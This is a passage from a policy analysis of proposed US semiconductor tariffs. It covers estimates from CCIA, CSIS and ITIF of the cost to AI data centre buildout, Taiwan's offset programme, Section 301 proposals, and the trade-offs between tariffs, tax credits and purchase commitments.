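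If data centres moved abroad, the United States would lose construction work and local tax revenue, but American AI companies would still have the compute. CCIA names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as likely destinations, partly because the large cloud companies already have sites there. Moving chips to the Gulf could create security problems that a data centre in Texas does not, but the chips would remain on the market.

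CCIA's main example of a cancellation is a 600-megawatt expansion of the Stargate data centre project in Abilene, Texas. The expansion fell through in March 2026 under financing strain. This shows that money problems can stop a large project, but it is little evidence of how many others a tariff would stop.

### How much of the tariff sellers would bear

CCIA assumes that buyers would bear nearly all of the tariff because the supply chain is concentrated and there are few American alternatives. The studies of the 2025 tariffs support this as a general rule: they found that US importers bore close to 90% of the cost.

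AI chips may be an exception while they are scarce. If a tax applied only to chips for China, Nvidia could sell them elsewhere instead of cutting its price. Avoiding an American tariff this way would be harder because, according to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If sellers moved a tenth of that to other countries, supply there would rise by more than a quarter and prices would fall, so most sellers would do better to cut their American prices.

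In a competitive market, American buyers would bear only 28 percent of a small tariff if factories could not increase output and buyers everywhere responded to price in the same way. That share equals the share of compute that goes to other countries. Construction costs would then rise by about 4.4 percent instead of 15.6 percent. The buyers' share would increase as factories expanded. If output grew by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, and buyers responded to price as CCIA assumes, they would bear about two thirds of the tariff.

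These numbers are rough, because Nvidia has market power and the tariff would be large, but they still show why CCIA's assumption fits the long run better than it fits a period of shortage. Nvidia's margin is large enough for it to cut prices. The companies that assemble its chips into servers have much thinner margins, so they could lower their prices only if Nvidia first lowered its own.

### CCIA's case for keeping the exemption

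CCIA's members include companies that would pay the tariff. The Next Web fairly calls the June estimate "an advocacy document with a methodology attached". CCIA's interest is a reason to be wary of the cancellation rates, which outsiders cannot check, but it does not make the calculation wrong.

CCIA's broader argument is stronger than its estimate of the total cost. The tariff is meant to encourage American chipmaking, but TSMC's plant in Arizona makes only a fraction of the chips that data centres need, and CCIA puts its costs 50 percent above those in Taiwan. Until 2030, companies would mostly pay the tariff because they would have nowhere else to buy the chips. CCIA also argues that data centres built now will need replacement chips later, which gives future American factories a market.

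Supporters of the tariff could answer that the cost gap is smaller than it looks. If making an H200 costs $7,500 in Taiwan and 50 percent more in Arizona, moving production there adds $3,750 per chip. A 25 percent duty on a $30,000 chip is $7,500, so Nvidia would save money by making the chip in Arizona once there was enough capacity. A permanent exemption for the largest buyers would remove that incentive.

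### The two CSIS analyses

CSIS has published two analyses of tariffs and data centres. The more detailed one is *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. CCIA helped fund it and cites its results, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent.

CSIS uses the same $2.7 trillion forecast but looks at chips alone. Servers account for 52 percent of data centre spending, and chips make up at least 81 percent of a server's value. Storage accounts for another 12 percent of spending, and about four fifths of that goes to chips. Chips therefore account for about 54 percent of the total, or roughly $1.44 trillion.

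The report's headline estimate is that a 100 percent tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to the cost, though CSIS does not expect the government to go that far. That total is too high on CSIS's own assumptions, because it requires every data centre chip to be imported, while CSIS says that the United States imports 60 percent of the chips it uses. At 60 percent, the added cost would be $864 billion. For AI chips, however, 100 percent may be closer to the truth than 60, since CCIA cites figures showing that the United States imports over 95 percent of its servers.

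CSIS also considers narrower tariffs. The table applies its inputs to a 25 percent rate and assumes no change in what companies buy.

| Scenario | Added cost | Share of the $2.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All chips and products taxed, all chips imported | $360 billion | 13% |
| All chips and products taxed, 60% of chips imported | $216 billion | 8% |
| Separate chips exempt, servers and other products taxed | $288 billion | 11% |
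| Chips from Taiwan exempt | $57 billion | 2% |
| Companies with US manufacturing exempt | Minimal | Close to 0% |

The third row assumes that all the chips are imports. Exempting chips imported on their own saves only a fifth of the cost, because about 80 percent of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other products.

The figure for Taiwan is $190 billion, half the $379 billion CSIS gives. It is the cost of a 100 percent tariff on 15.8 percent of the $1.2 trillion chip bill CSIS uses in this scenario, which is the share of data centre chips CSIS estimates the tariff would cover with Taiwan exempt. The true cost could be lower still, because Taiwan makes most AI chips and an exemption based on where the chip was made, rather than the server, would remove most of the tax.

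CSIS recommends exempting chips for US data centres for five years, which would protect the current buildout, and then phasing in the tariff as American factories reach set levels of output. Companies would have to report each year on where they buy chips and what they invest in the United States.

### Tariffs on metals and electrical equipment

Data centre builders already pay some tariffs. The United States charges a 50 percent tariff on steel, aluminium and many copper products. It imports about a quarter of its steel and half of its aluminium. In April 2026, the government excluded GPU boards and server racks from the metal tariffs. CSIS finds that the main tariff costs now come from structural steel and some cooling equipment, with smaller effects from cables and transformer parts.

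These costs are small compared with the cost of a tariff on servers. CSIS cites an estimate of $10 million per megawatt for the building, power and cooling, or $1 billion for a 100-megawatt data centre. Computing equipment would bring the total to about $2.9 billion. If 5 percent of the $1 billion were spent on imported metal products, a 50 percent tariff on them would add $25 million. A 15.6 percent tax on the whole project would add about $450 million.

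The metal tariffs could still cause delays if they make scarce equipment harder to get. *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, an earlier CSIS commentary by Philip Luck, says that American manufacturers meet only 20 percent of US demand for transformers. The special steel used in transformers faces a 50 percent tariff, which raises the cost of building them in the United States too. Luck estimated that tariffs then in force or proposed would add $75 billion to $100 billion in costs over five years, equivalent to 15 to 20 large data centres. The estimate is partly out of date because it predates both the April exclusions and the end of the emergency tariffs.

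Other estimates do not isolate the cost of ending the exemption. The American Action Forum's estimate of $4 billion to $8 billion a year assumes that exemptions continue. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (Long and Ostertag, 2026) models a tariff on chips across the whole economy. No academic study appears to have estimated the effect on data centres.

### From higher costs to less compute

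After a 15.6 percent rise in cost, a company with a fixed budget can buy 86.5 percent (1 ÷ 1.156) of the new compute it had planned, a loss of 13.5 percent.

To express this as a delay, compare it with how quickly compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. The delay is the time that growth takes to make up the loss:

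12 × ln(1.156) ÷ ln(2.5) = 1.9 months

| Case | Rise in cost | New compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's tax, fixed budgets | 15.6% | 13.5% | 1.9 months |
| CCIA's tax and its 20% loss of investment | 15.6% | 20% | 2.9 months |
| CSIS's chip share, all chips imported | 13.3% | 11.7% | 1.6 months |
| CSIS's chip share, 60% imported | 8% | 7.4% | 1.0 month |
| Buyers bear 28% of CCIA's tax | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.6 months |

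Every row except the second is based on a fixed budget. The delay would be shorter for a company whose compute is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, which would shorten the 1.9-month delay to 1.3 months. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the delay would be 1.5 months.

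The delay would stay the same length from year to year as long as compute kept growing at the same rate. American companies would have in March the compute they would otherwise have had in January, and the same would be true a year later. The delay would get longer if the tariff also slowed growth, for example by reducing the profits that companies use to buy the next generation of chips.

A loss of this size would hardly change the US lead over China. If the United States added 13.5 percent fewer new chips in a year when its stock would otherwise have tripled, it would have 12.6 times as much compute as China instead of about 14 times. H200 sales to China at the volume cap would narrow the lead more, to about 10 times.

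### Budgets, power and memory

Budgets are not completely fixed, so companies that expect large returns from AI could pay the tariff and build as planned, spending more for the same compute. Paying it was easier when they had cash to spare. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies would have to borrow more to cover the tariff, so CCIA's division between companies that fund themselves and companies that borrow may be becoming less useful.

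Construction depends on the supply of equipment as well as on money. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centres planned for 2026 face delays because of equipment shortages. If a site has to wait a year for a transformer or a grid connection, higher chip prices do not delay its opening further. Some of the projects CCIA counts as losses from the tariff would have slipped beyond 2030 anyway.

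If memory makers cannot increase output, the supply of memory limits how many AI chips the world can produce, whatever the United States charges on imports. A tariff could then send some chips to other countries or reduce what sellers earn, but it would not reduce the total. CSIS expects shortages, especially of memory, to raise chip prices further, and these increases could easily exceed the tariff. CCIA reports that the average value of the processing units imported from Mexico rose three and a half times between 2019 and 2025, though part of that rise reflects more powerful machines rather than higher prices for the same server.

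Measuring compute in operations per second also leaves out improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute. At the faster rate, growth would offset a 15.6 percent cost increase in a little over a month.

The effect of a tariff would vary by developer. Luck warned that a 100 percent chip tariff could raise the price of AI servers by 50 to 75 percent, which Google or Amazon might absorb but a lab with a budget under $10 million could not. By the same reasoning, a 25 percent tariff would raise the price by about 12 to 19 percent. Small labs that rent compute would pay through higher rental prices. If providers passed on the full 15.6 percent, an H200 that rents for $4 an hour would cost about 62 cents more per hour.

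CCIA wants the government to keep the exemption but remove the 100-megawatt threshold, so that the exemption covers all US data centres. If the government extended the tariff to newer chips and left the exemption unchanged, a lab could rent untaxed chips from a large cloud company, while a smaller provider competing for the lab's business might have to pay the duty on its chips.

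## Proposals for a wider chip tariff with relief for US manufacturers

The tariff that CCIA warns about, on newer chips and complete servers, would come in a second phase of Proclamation 11002. By early December 2026, the government had not adopted this phase or announced a rate, a list of goods or a start date.

### Status of the second phase

In December 2025, the Commerce Department recommended a two-phase plan. The first phase would consist of trade talks and the narrow 25 percent tariff. After the talks, the second phase would impose broader tariffs at "a rate of duty that is significant", with lower rates for companies that invest in US chip production. In the White House proclamation, the president wrote only that he "may consider" such tariffs, depending on the talks. They could cover chips, chipmaking equipment and products containing chips.

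The proclamation set no date for the second phase, but the law firm Thompson Hine thought it might come by 14 April 2026, when officials were due to report on the talks. Section 232 lets the president take other action if talks produce no agreement within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 July. Both dates passed without a wider tariff.

The plan resurfaced on 27 August, when Politico reported that the administration was considering broad chip tariffs and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to link relief to investment. Slashdot's *US Considers Fresh Round of Tariffs On Semiconductors* (2026) relays a CNBC account of the plan, which would extend the duties to more goods. Reports named laptops, games consoles and data centre servers.

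Lutnick confirmed on 2 September that a tariff was in preparation, but gave no rate, timing or list of products (황, 2026, *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비*). The Korea Times reported that he compared the approach to the administration's treatment of pharmaceuticals. The next day, South Korea's presidential office said that no details were final (The Korea Times, 2026, *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks*).

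Accounts of Lutnick's remarks differ on who would be exempt. Most describe relief for companies that produce in the United States, but Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes relief for companies that commit to doing so. Under the Law360 version, a company whose plant is still under construction would avoid several years of duty.

A smaller tariff already works in a similar way. On 6 August the president imposed a 15 percent duty on polysilicon, the raw material for chips and solar cells, starting on 4 December. *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026) reports that chip companies with US investments can get exemptions.

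### The Section 301 tariffs proposed in November

The newest tariff proposal would largely spare chips and servers. It relies on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against unfair foreign trade practices. On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies was "unreasonable" and burdened US commerce. USTR had listed semiconductors among the sectors of concern when the investigation began in March, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*.

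Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the proposed rates:

| Economy | Proposed maximum | With a new trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20% on most goods | Not applicable |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | Not applicable |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | Not applicable |

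The rate for China could rise to 40 percent if its trade truce with the United States fails, according to *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026). USTR has made no finding yet on Mexico, where many AI servers are assembled.

Taiwan matters most for AI hardware. USTR's notice on Taiwan excludes goods that Section 232 tariffs already cover, including semiconductors, according to 羅 (2026) in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*. An annex also exempts processors, memory chips, circuit boards, network switches and nearly all computers, including servers, whatever their use. The notice for South Korea also excludes semiconductors and IT devices, as 안 (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

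Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers from Taiwan are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A company that imported $1 million of server power supplies would owe $150,000 at the 15 percent rate, or as much as $250,000 under an alternative proposal to charge up to 25 percent. It would owe nothing if the same parts arrived inside a finished server. The proposal would therefore discourage companies from assembling servers in the United States.

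USTR's annex includes goods that are hard to buy elsewhere and goods on which a tariff could harm the wider economy. If servers are exempt for those reasons, the government will find it harder to justify taxing them in the second phase of the chip tariff.

None of these tariffs is in effect. Written comments on Taiwan are due by 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. Chinese-made chips face a separate Section 301 measure. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) set its rate at zero until 23 June 2027, when the rate will rise to a level that USTR must announce at least 30 days in advance.

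### The offset in the US–Taiwan agreement

An offset programme gives a company duty-free imports in proportion to the production capacity it builds in the United States. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore US Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* describes the clearest example, a trade and investment agreement with Taiwan that the Commerce Department announced in January 2026. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion.

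According to the department's summary, a Taiwanese company building a US chip plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during an approved construction period. Imports above that limit get a reduced rate. After the plant is complete, the duty-free allowance falls to 1.5 times the plant's capacity.

Suppose a company sells 400,000 chips a year in the United States, each with a customs value of $1,000. It builds a plant that can make 100,000 a year. The full tariff is 25 percent. Suppose also that the reduced rate is 15 percent both before and after the plant opens.

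| Stage | Imports | Duty-free | Taxed | Annual duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No US plant | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 | $100 million |
| Plant under construction | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | $22.5 million |
| Plant complete | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | $22.5 million |

The plant saves the company $77.5 million a year. If the company built capacity for 160,000 chips, it would owe no duty. Its US production would then cover 40 percent of its US sales, and the tariff would give it no reason to produce more there.

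The formula also gives the company a reason to delay finishing the plant. The company receives the whole saving before the plant makes any chips, and opening the plant doesn't reduce its duty further. If chips cost 50 percent more to make in the United States, as CCIA estimates, and the customs value equals the cost of making them in Taiwan, production at the plant would add $50 million a year to the company's costs. The government would have to enforce the construction deadline to prevent delays.

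The summary doesn't specify whether to count capacity in chips, silicon discs or dollars. If officials counted discs, a company could build a cheap plant for older chips and use its allowance to import expensive AI processors.

### Who gains and who pays

Companies that already have US plants under way would benefit most. TSMC is expanding in Arizona. South Korea's Samsung makes chips in Austin, Texas, and is building an advanced plant in nearby Taylor.

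Whether SK Hynix would get relief depends on the definition of capacity. On 27 August, the South Korean company broke ground on a plant in Indiana that will cost more than $4 billion, but the plant will package high-bandwidth memory, not make the memory chips. If only fabrication qualified for relief, SK Hynix might still have to pay the tariff on its memory.

Smaller chipmakers would fare worse. An advanced plant costs billions of dollars, and a maker of inexpensive chips for cars or appliances may not sell enough in the United States to justify one. Without a US plant, it would have to absorb the duty, raise its prices or leave the market.

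Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD would depend on their suppliers for tariff relief. TSMC's chips often enter the United States inside servers that other companies import, so the programme would help those importers only if TSMC could pass its allowance on to them. TSMC might then favour its largest customers or charge for the allowance. Long and Ostertag want chip designers and AI companies to earn offsets too. That would protect data centres, but a company could get relief without adding any chip production.

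Tariff relief for a manufacturer may not lower prices for its customers. If importers still owe $150 on each of the last chips needed to meet demand, the price of similar chips, including exempt ones, will tend to rise by up to $150. The manufacturer can keep that increase on chips that entered duty-free.

### Caps in other trade agreements

The US government has promised several trading partners to limit the rate. Its August 2025 joint statement with the European Union caps the total tariff on European chips at 15 percent. In November 2025 it promised South Korea terms at least as good as those in any later agreement covering a similar volume of chip trade, which in practice means an agreement with Taiwan. Japan's negotiators say the United States promised to treat Japan no worse than other countries.

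These promises would sharply reduce the effect of a high headline rate. The American Action Forum's estimate of the cost of a broad chip tariff fell by two thirds when the group accounted for trade agreements.

The caps come from agreements that a president could abandon, but the administration still appears to be following them. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports that the 15 percent Section 301 rates match ceilings already agreed. However, a cap on Taiwanese goods might not apply to the chips inside a server assembled in a third country such as Mexico, if customs officers treated the server as Mexican.

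### ITIF's model of a 25 percent tariff

ITIF published two pieces in June 2026 on what a tariff on all imported chips would do to the US economy. The full report, by Long and Ostertag, works through a chain of estimates:

1. The average US tariff on chips was 2.42 percent in 2025, so a 25 percent tariff raises it by 22.6 percentage points. The model assumes that prices of information and communications technology (ICT) rise by the same 22.6 percent.
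2. Buyers purchase 1.15 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price, so purchases fall by 26 percent.
3. The United States imported $48.1 billion of chips in 2025, and 26 percent of that is $12.5 billion.
4. The model counts that $12.5 billion as lost business equipment. It equals 3.2 percent of a stock of ICT equipment worth $396 billion.
5. GDP falls by 0.06 percent for each 1 percent of that stock lost, or by 0.19 percent in the first year.

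The annual loss grows as companies keep buying less equipment. By the tenth year, growth is 0.60 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

The shorter piece, ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth*, presents different figures and leaves out the 10 percent tariff.

| Tariff and period | Full report | Shorter piece |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, first year | 0.06% of GDP, $57 a person | Not included |
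| 10%, ten years | $497 billion, $1,454 a person | Not included |
| 25%, first year | 0.19% of GDP, $170 a person | 0.2% of GDP, over $58 billion, $170 a person |
| 25%, ten years | $1.6 trillion, $4,825 a person | $1.6 trillion, nearly $5,000 a person |
| 50%, first year | 0.40% of GDP, $358 a person | Over $122 billion |
| 50%, ten years | $12,825 a person | $4.4 trillion |

The results are the same apart from rounding. The full report uses a population of nearly 342 million, so $170 a person comes to $58 billion and $358 a person comes to $122 billion. The ten-year total of $12,825 a person comes to $4.4 trillion.

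The model's inputs are less reliable than its arithmetic. Chips are only part of the cost of a computer or phone, so a 22.6 percent rise in chip prices would raise the price of the finished product by a smaller percentage. The $396 billion stock also looks too small. Long and Ostertag derive it from manufacturers' equipment in 2022, but at the early 2026 rate Hsiao reports, one year's imports of computer processing units would equal almost three quarters of it. If the stock were three times as large, the first-year loss would be about 0.06 percent of GDP.

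Other choices make the estimated loss too small. The $48.1 billion excludes chips that arrive inside servers and other products, although the second phase could also tax those. ITIF acknowledges that a tariff on them would cost substantially more.

The model also assumes that every import pays the full rate, with no offset. If half of the imports entered duty-free, the average tariff would be 12.5 percent and the model's first-year loss would fall to about 0.08 percent of GDP. This estimate omits the extra cost of making chips in the United States and any benefit from a more secure supply. The model's results are best read as a rough guide to the cost of a tariff that does not bring factories back to the United States.

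### The security case and the 10 percent figure

The proclamation cites Commerce Department findings that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. Radar, missiles, power grids and hospital equipment depend on chips. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off supplies that no other country could quickly replace, and the damage could far exceed the cost of a tariff.

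A company that pays extra for American chips bears the whole cost but shares the benefit of a safer supply with the rest of the country, so private buyers have little reason to buy them. A tariff corrects this by making imports more expensive for every buyer. It also gives US plants customers, which a construction grant doesn't do. Companies are now choosing sites for plants that will operate for decades, so supporters can argue that waiting would lock in dependence on Asia.

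The 10 percent figure counts only chips "fully" made in the United States, so a fabrication plant that sends its chips to Taiwan for packaging would not raise it. ITIF puts the US share of world chip production at 12 percent. If the country uses a quarter of the world's chips, its plants make the equivalent of almost half of what it needs, though not necessarily the right types. This estimate and the 10 percent figure may use different measures, but the gap between them is consistent with most American-made chips going to Asia for packaging. Packaging plants such as SK Hynix's could therefore do more for US self-sufficiency per dollar than another fabrication plant.

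The second phase could also raise the cost of the plants it is meant to encourage. According to the proclamation, the United States makes too few advanced lithography and etching machines. A 15 percent tariff on imported chipmaking equipment would add $1.5 billion to the cost of a plant that needed $10 billion of it.

### Tariffs, subsidies and purchase commitments

Three of the largest foreign projects began before the government opened its chip tariff investigation in April 2025.

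| Plant | Announced | Progress by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | May 2020 | First factory in production since late 2024 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | Under construction |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | April 2024 | Ground broken in August 2026 |

All three received federal grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2024 that the US share of world chipmaking capacity would reach 14 percent by 2032, compared with 8 percent without the act. The association represents companies that receive the subsidies, so it had an interest in a favourable forecast. TSMC chose Arizona two years before the act passed, which shows that subsidies were not the only reason to build.

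Tariff threats have produced larger promises. TSMC pledged another $100 billion in March 2025, and Taiwan's $250 billion commitment came out of tariff talks. If companies keep these promises, the threats will have achieved a great deal at little public cost. But ITIF notes that most of the announced plants are years from opening.

The company in the earlier example pays $1,000 to make each chip in Taiwan and $1,500 to make it in the United States, so a policy must be worth at least $500 per American-made chip to close the gap.

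| Policy | Value per US-made chip | Closes the $500 gap? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% tariff, no offset | $150 | No |
| 25% tariff, no offset | $250 | No |
| 15% tariff with Taiwan's offset | $375 | No |
| 25% tariff with Taiwan's offset and reduced rate | $775 | Yes |
| 35% tax credit, if half the US cost is for the plant | About $263 | No |
| Contract to buy chips at US cost | $500 | Yes, for the contracted quantity |

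A tariff capped at 15 percent would close the gap only if combined with the tax credit. The offset is worth more than the table shows, because the company also saves duty during construction. At 15 percent, the company would save $37.5 million a year while building the plant and lose $12.5 million a year after opening it. The savings from four years of construction would cover 12 years of those losses, before interest.

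The answer changes if American production is cheaper than CCIA thinks. AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5 to 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. At 10 percent, the gap would be only $100 a chip, and any policy in the table would close it. The main obstacle would then be the time it takes to build plants, which a tariff does little to shorten. TSMC's Arizona plant began production more than four years after the company announced it, so a similar plant announced in response to a tariff in early 2027 would open around 2031.

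A company also has to believe the policy will last. A president can end a Section 232 tariff by proclamation, leaving the owner of an expensive US plant to compete with untaxed imports. Long and Ostertag want Congress to give these tariffs annual reviews and automatic expiry dates. That would limit the cost of a bad tariff but make a tariff less useful to a company planning a plant that will run for 20 years.

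A tax credit is safer for the investor because most of its value comes when the company builds the plant. The current 35 percent credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. Long and Ostertag recommend extending it to 2030 and broadening it to cover research and design. But the credit subsidizes a plant without guaranteeing that the plant will have customers.

A purchase commitment addresses that weakness. In the example, the government could spend $50 million a year to cover the extra $500 per chip on 100,000 chips, and the plant would have an enforceable contract. The armed forces buy too few chips to support many advanced plants, so large private buyers would also have to commit to purchases. The government could make the data centre exemption conditional on such contracts, though it has not proposed this.

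*US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who doubt that tariffs alone would move much chip production. Chinese state media have an interest in criticising US tariffs, but the record of plants built so far supports the analysts' point. An extended tax credit and purchase contracts for chips both made and packaged in the United States would together probably raise the 10 percent figure more than a tariff capped at 15 percent. A higher tariff with an offset could add to that effect, but only if companies expected it to outlast the president who imposed it.
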